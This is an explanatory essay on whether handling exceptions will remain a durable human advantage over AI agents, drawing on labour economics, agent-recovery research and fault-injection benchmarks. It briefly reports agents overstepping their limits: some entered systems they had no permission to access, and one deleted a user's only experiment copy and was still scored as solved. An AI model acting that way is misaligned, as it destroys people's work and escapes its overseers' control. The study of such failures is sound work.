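# Is exception handling the last durable human advantage over AI agents?

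## What the claim says and what would make it true

Exception handling means dealing with exceptions, which are cases that a normal procedure or current plan does not cover, or in which it fails. In offices, warehouses and control rooms, people have long done this work while machines took over the repetitive part. The repetitive part is now passing to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Many people who expect agents to do most routine work also expect humans to keep an advantage when something unexpected happens and someone has to remake the plan. The strongest version of the claim is that this advantage will last and that no other will.

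Companies already plan around a version of this claim. Microsoft describes one person running several coding agents against a shared backlog while the agents "surface exceptions for human review". That person has a supervisory role, which means watching over agents and stepping in when they fail or ask for help. Whether such jobs last depends partly on what people are supposed to do better than agents.

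### One cancelled delivery

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent orders forty pump seals, pays the supplier's invoice with freight included, and books a carrier. The next morning the carrier cancels. The factory's written procedure covers a cancellation before payment but not after it, and a production line needs the seals by Friday.

First, someone or something has to notice that there is a fault. An explicit failure produces an error signal, such as an error message from a carrier's booking system. A silent failure returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error signal, as when the tracking page still shows a Thursday arrival for a parcel that no truck has collected. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents whose tools break, gives the example of a stock count that turns negative because an inventory update came late. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning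 with large sets of tools, also includes tools that return a false value and so mislead the planning that follows. Noticing an explicit failure takes little more than reading the message, but to notice a silent one, an agent or a person needs some prior idea of what a sensible result looks like.

The next step is to diagnose the cause. If the truck broke down, the same carrier may be able to come tomorrow. If the carrier has dropped the route, the factory needs a different one. If the supplier declared the wrong weight, every carrier will refuse the load until somebody corrects the paperwork. Zhu and colleagues separate transient faults, which a retry fixes, from permanent ones, which require another route or an orderly stop. An agent that mistakes a permanent fault for a transient one can keep retrying without success.

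Replanning means changing the sequence of actions while keeping the same goal, because the old sequence no longer works. A second carrier or the supplier's own van could deliver the seals, or a sister plant might lend some. Sometimes no plan will work, and the right response is to report that the Friday deadline can't be met.

The last step is to act with authority. The second carrier wants payment before the first has refunded anything, so somebody has to decide whether the seals are worth going over budget. An agent can know exactly what to do here and lack the right to do it. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reported in March 2025 that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, handed control back to the user for login credentials and payment details in an early demonstration. Passing a case from an agent to a person, or from one person to a more expert one, is called escalation.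 Operator escalated because it needed permission, not because typing in a card number is difficult.

Exception handling consists of all four steps, and being good at one is only weak evidence of being good at the others. An agent might replan very well once told of a problem but never notice the problem on its own.

An exception also differs from a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions under which developers trained or tuned a system and those in which it is used. The cancelled delivery falls outside the factory's procedure, but a model's vast training data probably includes many similar stories. An invoice in an odd layout is routine for the factory but may be new to the model. Evidence that agents have trouble with unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that they have trouble with exceptions.

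### Where the idea comes from

The claim is about seventy years older than today's agents. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. Machines were better at speed and force, repetitive tasks, brief storage of information, deduction, and doing many things at once. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, long-term memory, improvising, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. The last three come close to describing exception handling. But Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and did not claim that the human advantages would last, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in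 the future".

Survey respondents have since rated machines ahead of humans on half of the human column: detection, perception and long-term memory. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (De Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports the responses of 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries to the list's statements. It reports no such reversal for improvisation, induction or judgment. The survey measured belief, not ability, and predates today's agents by a decade. It may still help explain why the claim calls exception handling the "last" advantage, since the strengths left on the human list mostly concerned handling exceptions.

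Economists had a reason to think those items might stay with people. Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Programmers could automate only what somebody could spell out as rules, so people kept the work that relied on tacit knowledge, which they acquire by practice and cannot fully state. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, built on this argument in 2014 but revised his position in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), where he argued that AI systems can pick up tacit knowledge much as people do. He wrote that AI has a "capacity to depart from script, to improvise based on training and experience", and improvising was Fitts's own term for what people did better.

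In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) hopes that AI will let more workers take on decisions now reserved for doctors or lawyers, though he calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. He does not conclude that people will drop out, but his revision removes the old general reason for thinking that improvisation can't be automated, so anyone who still thinks so needs a new reason.

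*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) takes a different approach by studying the workers themselves. It describes an imaginary Uber driver who shaves off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file, so the software suspends his account. In Hyderabad, a woman paid by the task compares the two pictures against a timer and clicks "okay", and the driver picks up his passenger without learning of the check. Checks like this were real, and by the book's figures they decided about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, roughly 13,000 a day. The work splits along the steps described above, with software detecting the mismatch, a person diagnosing it, and software restoring the account.

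Gray and Suri call the gap between what people and computers can do the "last mile" of automation. Their paradox is that the gap never fully closes, because engineers who close it in one place move on to new applications that fail in new ways. Gray had already called this "a moving frontier" in the Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015), where she added that the people who used to solve each newly automated problem are "continually displaced".

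### Who holds it now, and who does not

Jason Gorman, who runs the software training firm Codemanship, gives one of the more explicit recent versions of the claim in *Out-Of-Distribution Checks* (2026). He writes the reliability of a single agent step as R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P), where C is the probability that the model gets the step right and P is the probability that a check catches the error if it doesn't. If C and P are both 0.9, R is 0.99. Over N steps reliability falls to R^N, so an agent with R = 0.99 that must stay above 0.95 overall can take five steps before somebody needs to look. Gorman argues that automated checks catch only the errors somebody anticipated, and that people can catch the rest because "we can know what we don't know", recognise something as new, and learn from very little data. He doesn't think self-correcting agents solve this, because the large language models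 inside most agents "don't learn".

The arithmetic is sound if errors are independent and R stays constant, but it doesn't require the extra checker to be human. A second agent that misses different errors would also raise P. How much a person raises P depends on the share of remaining errors they catch, which Gorman does not estimate. He cites research in which long workflows stabilised only with people in the loop, and he calls the theory a hypothesis. He also uses "out-of-distribution" for any error that nobody wrote a check for. This is broader than distribution shift, because a test suite can miss a bug that is well represented in the model's training data.

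*When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), a *Fortune* commentary by the founder of an investor-relations technology firm, starts from incidents in which OpenAI's agents met an obstacle and improvised a way into systems they had no permission to access. The agents replanned effectively but without authority, so Bolling's worry is about "which decisions should stay distinctly human". Her examples concern relationships, such as the customer who needs a phone call or the employee whose behaviour signals a problem that no dashboard will show. The employee example is a claim about who can notice a problem, and she offers no comparison between people and agents to support it.

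People who sell or study automation often hold part of this view. In a book excerpt published by StartupCafe.ro (2026), Daniel Dines, who has run an automation company for twenty years, writes that the hard part "was never the so-called happy path" but exceptions, judgment calls and handoffs. He adds that agents can now check their work, correct themselves and keep going for hours, though his company has a commercial interest in that claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) expects AI to amplify people, barring a discontinuity such as AI that rapidly improves itself, and advises them to cultivate "agency and taste and judgment".

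The best-known opponent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. New technologies usually leave gaps that people fill. A machine may make widgets, for example, but somebody must still load it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI differs because developers measure each model's weaknesses, collect tasks that expose them and train the next model on those tasks. Image generators once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many observers thought the flaw was permanent. "Pretty much every such weakness gets addressed quickly," Amodei writes. This answers Gorman's remark about learning, which does not cover the possibility that a deployed model learns little from its mistakes while its successor learns a good deal.

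Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei also invoked Amdahl's law in May 2026. Under this law, the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system, so the part of a job that still needs a person limits how fast the job can be done. If agents did nine tenths of a job instantly, the job could go at most ten times faster. Axios questioned executives' promises to keep people in the loop. It said these promises assume that people decide better than AI, which is not always true, and may turn out to be "just a placeholder".

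### Three readings

These writers disagree partly because they are defending different propositions.

On the capability reading, people are better than agents at handling exceptions. Showing this requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions, with the same information, tools and time as the agent. The agent's failure rate alone is not enough, because if an agent misses seven silent failures in ten, people might miss two or nine. The conditions should also resemble the job, because a supervisor who steps in after hours of watching is in a worse position than a fresh volunteer, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued about fallback operators in 1983. The measurements also have to separate the steps of exception handling, since people could be better at diagnosing exceptions without being better at noticing them.

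On the economic reading, exceptions are still the best use of people's time even if agents handle them better. Say an agent can process 100 routine orders or resolve 10 exceptions in an hour, and a person 4 orders or 2 exceptions. The agent is better at both, but resolving an exception takes the time it could have spent on 10 orders, while the person gives up only 2. A firm short of both agents and people therefore gets more done by giving people the exceptions. Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on agent time being scarce and on handovers taking little time or money. Amodei doubts that it would protect anyone for long. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, he argues, even tiny transaction costs can cancel the gain, and wages may be very low even where some trade survives. Proving the claim would require cost figures for each resolved exception, including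 handovers and mistakes, and evidence that computing capacity is the constraint, neither of which a benchmark score can provide.

On the third, institutional reading, people keep the role because law, liability or trust requires a person in it, even if they have no advantage in skill or cost. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes this case in *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. A construction contract sets a delivery month but does not cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. A manager settles it by using what Oliver Hart and John Moore called residual decision rights, the authority to decide whatever contracts and processes left open. Garicano calls these rights "not a cognitive task, but an institutional one". The holder must be someone whom colleagues trust with private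 information, whom others can sue or fire, and whose decisions the losing side will accept as fair. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk he gave in July, gives the same reasons for thinking that AI cannot hold authority.

This reading holds if the role would survive even when people generally agreed that the agent decides better. Statutes, insurance terms and customers' refusals would count as evidence, provided the person makes the decision and doesn't just sign it. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire such standing, since societies built courts and licensing bodies over centuries. Legal protection also doesn't favour exceptions in particular. Garicano's example of a job with very little mess is truck driving, and *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer such jobs survive mostly through regulation.

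### What "durable" and "last" add

A durable advantage is a gap that persists across model generations. A single experiment on one date cannot show that, however wide the gap. Researchers would have to test successive models and people on comparable exceptions and see whether the gap shrinks, using new exceptions each time because developers can train on old ones. On Gray and Suri's account of the frontier, there may always be some exceptions that only people can resolve, although no particular kind stays that way for more than a few years. Exception handling could then remain a durable human advantage even though the specific jobs within it did not last.

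The value of human labour depends on whether that remainder ever reaches zero. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), contrasts two simple economies. With a single kind of worker, output in the first is Y = Q^(1−α) × L^α, where Q is computing power, L is labour and α reflects the share of tasks that still need people. An extra unit of labour adds αY/L, so its value rises with output. If exceptions keep α above zero, the people who handle them gain as agents multiply. In the second economy, machines can do every task and output is Y = A(Q + κL), where A is a productivity constant and κ is the computing power that a unit of labour saves. An extra unit of labour then adds Aκ, however rich the economy becomes. People could still resolve exceptions in that economy, but growth would be the same if machines did the work instead.

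"Last" is harder to justify than "durable", because it requires that humans have no other lasting advantage. The economist Alex Imas, whose argument Silicon Continent summarises, expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance, where customers pay partly for work to be done by a human. Amodei is less certain about this human touch than about his other points, though he doubts that it can employ nearly everyone. If Imas is right about even a modest part of the economy, exception handling is not the last human advantage, even if it is durable. People who pay to hear a live pianist, for example, are paying for a human performer even when there are no exceptions to handle.

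## Why exceptions might stay with people, and why they might not

Exceptions might stay with people because rare events leave few examples to learn from. Suppose a thousand different things can go wrong with a delivery, each about once in 100,000 orders. Together they disrupt about one order in a hundred, but at a factory that places 10,000 orders a year, each particular problem will occur only about once a decade. A model trained only on that factory's records would learn very little about any of them.

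The factory's purchasing clerk has seen no more cases than the model has, so scarcity favours people only if they learn more from each example, as Gorman maintains. Pooling records from many factories would also make examples less scarce. A developer with data from a thousand such factories would see each kind of disruption about 100 times a year, so an agent may have been trained on cases that are new to the factory. But firms would have to record how they resolved each case and let others train on those records, which they may refuse to do.

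A second reason is that nobody can write a procedure or contract that covers every case. That explains why exceptions keep arising, but not why a person should resolve them. An agent that has learned from examples can still act where the rules run out, though it may lack the residual decision rights that Luis Garicano describes.

People also know things that nobody has recorded. A dispatcher may know that the night guard will sign for a parcel after six, though no file mentions it. Some unrecorded knowledge is tacit, and in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) agree with Autor that AI can acquire it. They add that firms can then run as many copies of the AI as their computing power allows, while a person can use the knowledge in only one place at a time. Their argument doesn't cover local knowledge, though. General training won't tell an agent about the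 night guard, so it has to ask somebody or find out by trying. But if agents place all the routine orders, they will also deal with the guard, and in time they may know more about him than the dispatcher does.

### Finding the answer during the task

An agent that can experiment doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after many attempts. They did worse when no error message prompted them. For example, ten agent configurations completed all three steps of a farming routine, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

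*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on feedback in 2,518 agent runs. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed their errors more often but stayed stuck. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that asking a model to correct its own reasoning without outside feedback does not reliably improve its accuracy and can reduce it.

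Experimenting also has to be low-risk. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this danger by saving matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment, so that the agent can go back and try again with what it has learned. Success rates rose across several models and harnesses (the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and actions). But the method covers only an environment that the framework controls, so it can't undo a payment to a carrier.

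### Turning exceptions into training data

Each resolved exception can also become a new rule or training example, though how much this helps seems to depend on the kind of example. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested computer-use agents by placing them partway through runs that had already gone wrong. Further training on successful runs from a clean start raised one model's ordinary success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on recoveries worked better. A 35-billion-parameter model, which completed only 24.5% of tasks from a clean start, learned to recover from 14.9% of the states in which the much stronger Kimi K3 had failed, a higher share than Kimi K3 itself managed.

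Models can also be trained to notice errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and none found it in more than a third of them. The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It did better than all six, and it also worked in a scientific field it hadn't been trained on. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by the same agent, success on a set of computer-terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This counts against the idea that only a person can provide the check that agents lack, although choosing among finished attempts is different from rescuing one in progress.

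These results favour Amodei's view that developers can train weaknesses away, as do later experiments showing that agents can be trained to adapt to changed environments. The results also suggest that current agents recover poorly partly because they were trained on runs in which little went wrong. Still, 14.9% is a low rate, and developers can collect examples of recovery only from failures that somebody has found.

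### The arithmetic of recovery

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Let p be the probability, at each step, of an error that will ruin the task unless someone repairs it, and let r be the share of those errors that someone does repair. If errors are independent and repairs take no extra steps, Gorman's formula, with r as the chance of catching an error, gives the probability of completing n steps as

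S = (1 − p(1 − r))^n.

An agent with a 1% error rate per step and no repairs has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.2% and the chance rises to about 82% (0.998^100).

| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 69 |
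| 30% | 0.7% | 50% | 99 |
| 55% | 0.45% | 64% | 154 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 82% | 346 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95% | 1,386 |

In the formula, a higher repair rate and a lower error rate are interchangeable, so repairing half of all errors instead of none helps as much as halving the number of errors. An agent that never learned to recover could therefore still become reliable by making very few mistakes.

When measured, the share of errors that agents repair is well below 80%. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors, mostly by agents built on 2025 models. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Rahman and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the whole task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake,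 and in 38.5% of those runs they never detected it.

Newer models also score low, but on a harder sample. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 21.7% and 23.7% of the states they faced. Those states came from runs the same models had already failed, so the figures exclude every error they had repaired along the way. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, later fixed 18.74% of its erroneous steps.

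None of these shares can be used directly in the formula, because errors are not independent. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the following step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This may be partly because models make more errors when they can see their earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that performance improved when a model saw only its most recent turns, although this works only on tasks that don't depend on what happened much earlier.

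If an agent has a 1% chance of erring after each correct step, its chance of completing 100 steps without error is 0.99^100, whether or not errors cluster. Clustering makes repair harder, though, because an agent that has just erred is likely to err again while trying to fix the problem. That is a reason to give the repair to somebody else, but a second agent with a clean context might do as well as a person.

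### What success rates reveal about recovery

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tried to infer how agents fail from their success rates alone. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If so, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by T50, its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times T50.

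For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to a constant hazard, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks in which any failure is final, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". But the recovery formula also produces a constant hazard with any fixed repair share, including 80%. The fit suggests that unrepaired errors arrive at a steady rate, but it doesn't show how many errors the agent repaired.

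The human curve looked different, with people succeeding on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. A constant hazard predicts 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the curve might only reflect differences in ability. If each person has a constant hazard but some are more able than others, the able ones account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the pooled hazard falls as tasks get longer even though no individual's does.

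Evidence soon counted against a constant hazard. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a ratio of about three. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Every model had a κ below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.37 for humans, and larger models were no closer to the human value.

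This persuaded Ord to abandon his earlier view, as he explained in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He estimated a value of about 0.6 for agents. At that value, an agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would complete about 9% of tasks eight times as long as that horizon, compared with 22% for the person. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent would complete 84% and the person 74%. If this difference came from error correction, it would be a measured human advantage in one part of exception handling.

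It may not come from error correction. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because tasks with constant but different hazards produce the same curve, just as a mixture of people does. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's repeated runs. For several leading models, the estimates suggested a rising one. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

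A controlled test contradicted the assumption. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. In a later experiment, Zhao traced most of the effect on this model to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th value and set the second half as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. The sums are very different from real agent work, but the results show that a task can get harder with length for reasons unrelated to recovery.

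The time people take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. The human curve could reflect better recovery, a mix of people or a mix of tasks, and METR's success rates don't show which of these is right. Direct counts of repaired errors are better evidence about agents, but the counts above don't include people working on the same tasks.

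### Management by exception

Even if people keep handling the exceptions, the work may not need many people. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains why firms separate exceptions from routine work. Finding the right person for each problem is difficult, so production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the others up to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that the early empirical research largely supported such models.

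The number of workers one expert can support follows from the expert's time. Let each worker take on one case per period and refer a share q of cases, and let each referral use a fraction h of the expert's period. With n workers, referrals take up n × q × h of that period. The expert is fully occupied when this equals 1, so the span is

n = 1/(hq).

If h is 0.2 and workers refer 10% of cases, one expert supports 50 workers. If better workers refer only 2%, the same expert supports 250. The firm then needs a fifth as many experts for the same volume of work, so the number of expert jobs holds steady only if the volume grows fivefold. The cases that workers still refer may be harder, though. If h rises to 0.5 as referrals fall to 2%, one expert supports 100 workers instead of 250.

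The formula assumes that referrals arrive evenly and that workers know when they have failed. In practice, referrals can surge and queue, and an agent that fails without noticing refers nothing. Suppose that, to catch these failures, the expert spends 1% of a period checking each case, whether or not the agent referred it. The span becomes 1/(hq + 0.01), and with h at 0.2 and q at 2% it drops from 250 to about 71. The expert then spends most of their time looking for exceptions, so better automatic detection would save more human labour than better replanning.

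### When AI works below people and when it works above them

Ide and Talamàs put AI agents into this hierarchy. Each person has knowledge z between 0 and 1 and can solve any problem whose difficulty is below z. Difficulty is spread evenly, so a worker refers a share 1 − z of cases, which replaces q. Before AI, the less knowledgeable people are workers and the more knowledgeable are "solvers". AI agents all have the same knowledge, z_AI, and can do either job.

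If z_AI falls within the range of the existing workers, the AI is "basic". It makes routine work cheap, which raises the demand for solvers, and some people move up from routine work to exceptions. If z_AI falls within the range of the existing solvers, the AI is "advanced". AI agents then resolve exceptions cheaply, and the least knowledgeable human solvers go back to routine work.

In both cases, every human solver knows at least as much as the AI. Suppose knowledge is evenly spread across the economy and h is 0.5. Before AI, about the top 24% of people are solvers. AI with knowledge of 0.425 is basic and draws more people into solving. AI with knowledge of 0.85 is advanced and leaves at most the top 15% as solvers. So the popular expectation that agents will do the routine work and people will handle exceptions is correct for basic AI but wrong for most people once AI passes the level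 of existing experts.

Pay for resolving exceptions can fall before anyone loses the role. In the model, a person with knowledge s who resolves exceptions for AI workers earns n(z_AI) × (s − z_AI), where z_AI is the AI's knowledge and n is the number of AI workers the person can support. Better AI raises n but narrows the knowledge gap, and the narrower gap has the larger effect for everyone below the very top of the knowledge scale. With h at 0.5, a person with knowledge of 0.95 earns 1.83 units of output when the AI's knowledge is 0.425 and 1.67 when it is 0.7.

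Some of this depends on how Ide and Talamàs set up their model. They keep the AI's knowledge, z_AI, below 1 while human knowledge extends to 1, so some people can always solve what the AI cannot. They therefore assume that the human advantage lasts. They also put all problems on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. Real agents may replan better than an expert and still miss a fault that a novice would see, so they could be better than people at handling some exceptions and worse at others.

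A rule written to keep people in charge of the work could leave AI handling the exceptions. If technology or law allows AI only to advise, people keep the production work and AI helps with the problems they can't solve. In the model, this tends to benefit the least knowledgeable people most, though total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

Someone has an absolute advantage in a task if they do it better or faster than others. In the earlier example, the agent had that advantage in both orders and exceptions. But the person had to give up only 2 orders to handle an exception, while the agent had to give up 10, so the person had the comparative advantage in exceptions and should take them.

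That conclusion would still hold if the agent were ten times faster at both jobs, but it could reverse if the agent improved only at exceptions. If the agent still processed 100 orders an hour but could resolve 60 exceptions in the same time, it would give up fewer than 2 orders for each exception, and the person should switch to processing orders. In Ide and Talamàs's model, advanced AI similarly pushes people back into routine work.

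A comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. In the original example, the two exceptions the person handles in an hour save the firm 12 minutes of agent time. If an agent costs $10 an hour, that hour of the person's work is worth at most $2. The saving disappears if the agent spends 6 minutes briefing the person on each case, because it could have resolved the case itself in that time.

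All of this requires agent time to be scarce. For most of their analysis, Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more work than people and AI can do, so everybody has a job, including people who know less than the AI. In an extension, computing power outgrows the supply of work, and people need an absolute advantage over the AI to stay employed. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it can't solve.

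## Experiments that make an agent's tools fail

One way to test which problems agents fail to solve is fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break one of an agent's tools in a task it can normally do and watch what happens. Error counts from ordinary runs mix the agent's own mistakes with problems from outside. With an injected fault, researchers know what went wrong and what would have fixed it, and they can run the same task again without the fault.

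### ToolMaze

ToolMaze, a test that Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026, has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services such as flight booking and currency conversion. Its 400 tasks are split evenly across four levels of complexity. At the lowest level, an agent makes five to seven tool calls in a row and has no alternative to any of them. The second level adds steps that another tool or a short series of tools can also perform. At the third level, the agent can replace a whole chain of tools with a different one. The top level combines several such choices in tasks that average 11 calls.

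Every task has a clean version and four faulty ones, in which the fault is either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. Transient faults affect only the first call to a tool. At the lowest level there is no other route, so the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and report that the task can't be done. If the agent picks the alternative tool first, the fault moves to that tool, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

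Zhu and colleagues report how often agents succeed at the whole task and also a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (runs in which the agent met the fault and responded correctly) / (runs in which the agent met the fault).

An agent responds correctly if it retries successfully, switches to a working alternative, or stops when there is no alternative. It can therefore recover from the fault and still fail the task because of a later mistake.

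Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best clean score, succeeding on 77% of tasks. Under explicit transient faults, where it only had to repeat the call, it succeeded on 49% of tasks and had a recovery rate of about 60%. Under explicit permanent faults, it succeeded on 27% of tasks overall, with 55% at the second level, about 23% at the two higher levels, and 6% at the lowest level, where the right response was to stop. Under either kind of silent fault, it succeeded on about 6% of tasks overall.

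Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the silent faults and told it to make the corruption obvious to a human or AI reader. Examples include a confirmed booking with no booking number, and the weather in Tokyo in reply to a question about Beijing. The faults also had to corrupt values that later steps used, so an agent that accepted them would usually carry the error forward.

But the instructions may explain part of the failure. The standard prompt required agents to complete every sub-task and never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge. It didn't mention that tools might fail or that agents were allowed to stop. An agent that continued after a permanent fault was therefore following its instructions, even though this was a mistake under ToolMaze's rules.

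### What a warning changes

Zhu and colleagues conclude that replanning is a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting". They tested prompting by adding a short warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The warning told agents to check whether results made sense, and to stop and explain if no available tool could complete a required step, but it didn't identify the broken tool. In the success rates below, the figure before each arrow is for the standard prompt and the figure after it is for the prompt with the warning.

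| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 75.5% | 27% → 39.5% | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6% → 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% → 65.25% | 30% → 42.5% | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 68% → 71.25% | 34.75% → 46.75% | 12% → 25.5% | 9.75% → 19.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.25% | 22.75% → 25.25% | 9.5% → 9.25% | 7.25% → 9% |

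The warning removed nearly all the damage that explicit transient faults did to Claude's results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regained 36.5 of the 64.5 points it had lost to silent transient faults. Gemini also became much better at giving up on tasks with an explicit permanent fault and no alternative route, where its success rate rose from 9% to 60%. The warning was only a few sentences long, so it can't have taught Gemini to recognise a dead end. Gemini must already have had much of that ability without using it.

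The conclusion about prompting is therefore too strong for the best models, though it describes MiniMax-M2.7 well. Elsewhere, Zhu and colleagues call the warning a "partial mitigation", which fits their results better because Gemini, even with the warning, remained far below its clean score under silent faults.

A permanent warning might also do harm when nothing is broken, such as by making an agent reject good data. ToolMaze probably doesn't measure this, since Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on tasks with faults. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a related kind of advice did harm. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was given a list of lessons from past failures while it shopped on a simulated website. Keeping the whole list in view lowered its average reward from 0.364 to 0.296. In one run with lessons of this kind, an agent found a matching product but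 kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

Their system, Sentry, instead monitors the agent's recent steps and supplies a few relevant lessons when it detects a failure. Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment Sentry would have stepped in, then let one copy of each continue with help and the other without. Sentry's own verifier judged that the agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of the helped copies and 33.5% of the others. Human annotators agreed with about 82% of the verifier's verdicts. The helped copy had the better final score in 74 pairs and the worse one in 25, and the rest were ties.

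The monitor in these runs was a second copy of the agent's own small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and it provided a useful check by reviewing the agent's work separately and at the right time. Gorman, by contrast, argues that people can catch the errors that automated checks miss.

### Does fault tolerance lag behind scale?

Zhu and colleagues also report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task execution. If this held generally, it would support the idea that exceptions will stay difficult for agents after routine work becomes easy. They calculated the figure by fitting straight lines to the scores of six open-weight models against the logarithm of model size. For each tenfold increase in parameters, clean success rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88.

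Six models are very few for such a fit, and these came from four developers, so they differ in training as well as size. Only two belong to the same generation of one family, the Qwen3.5 models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. The larger has about eleven times as many parameters, but the two performed almost the same under the standard prompt, with clean success rates of 41.5% for the smaller and 42% for the larger, and average recovery rates of 29.5% and 29.6%. The fitted lines may therefore reflect differences between developers more than differences in scale.

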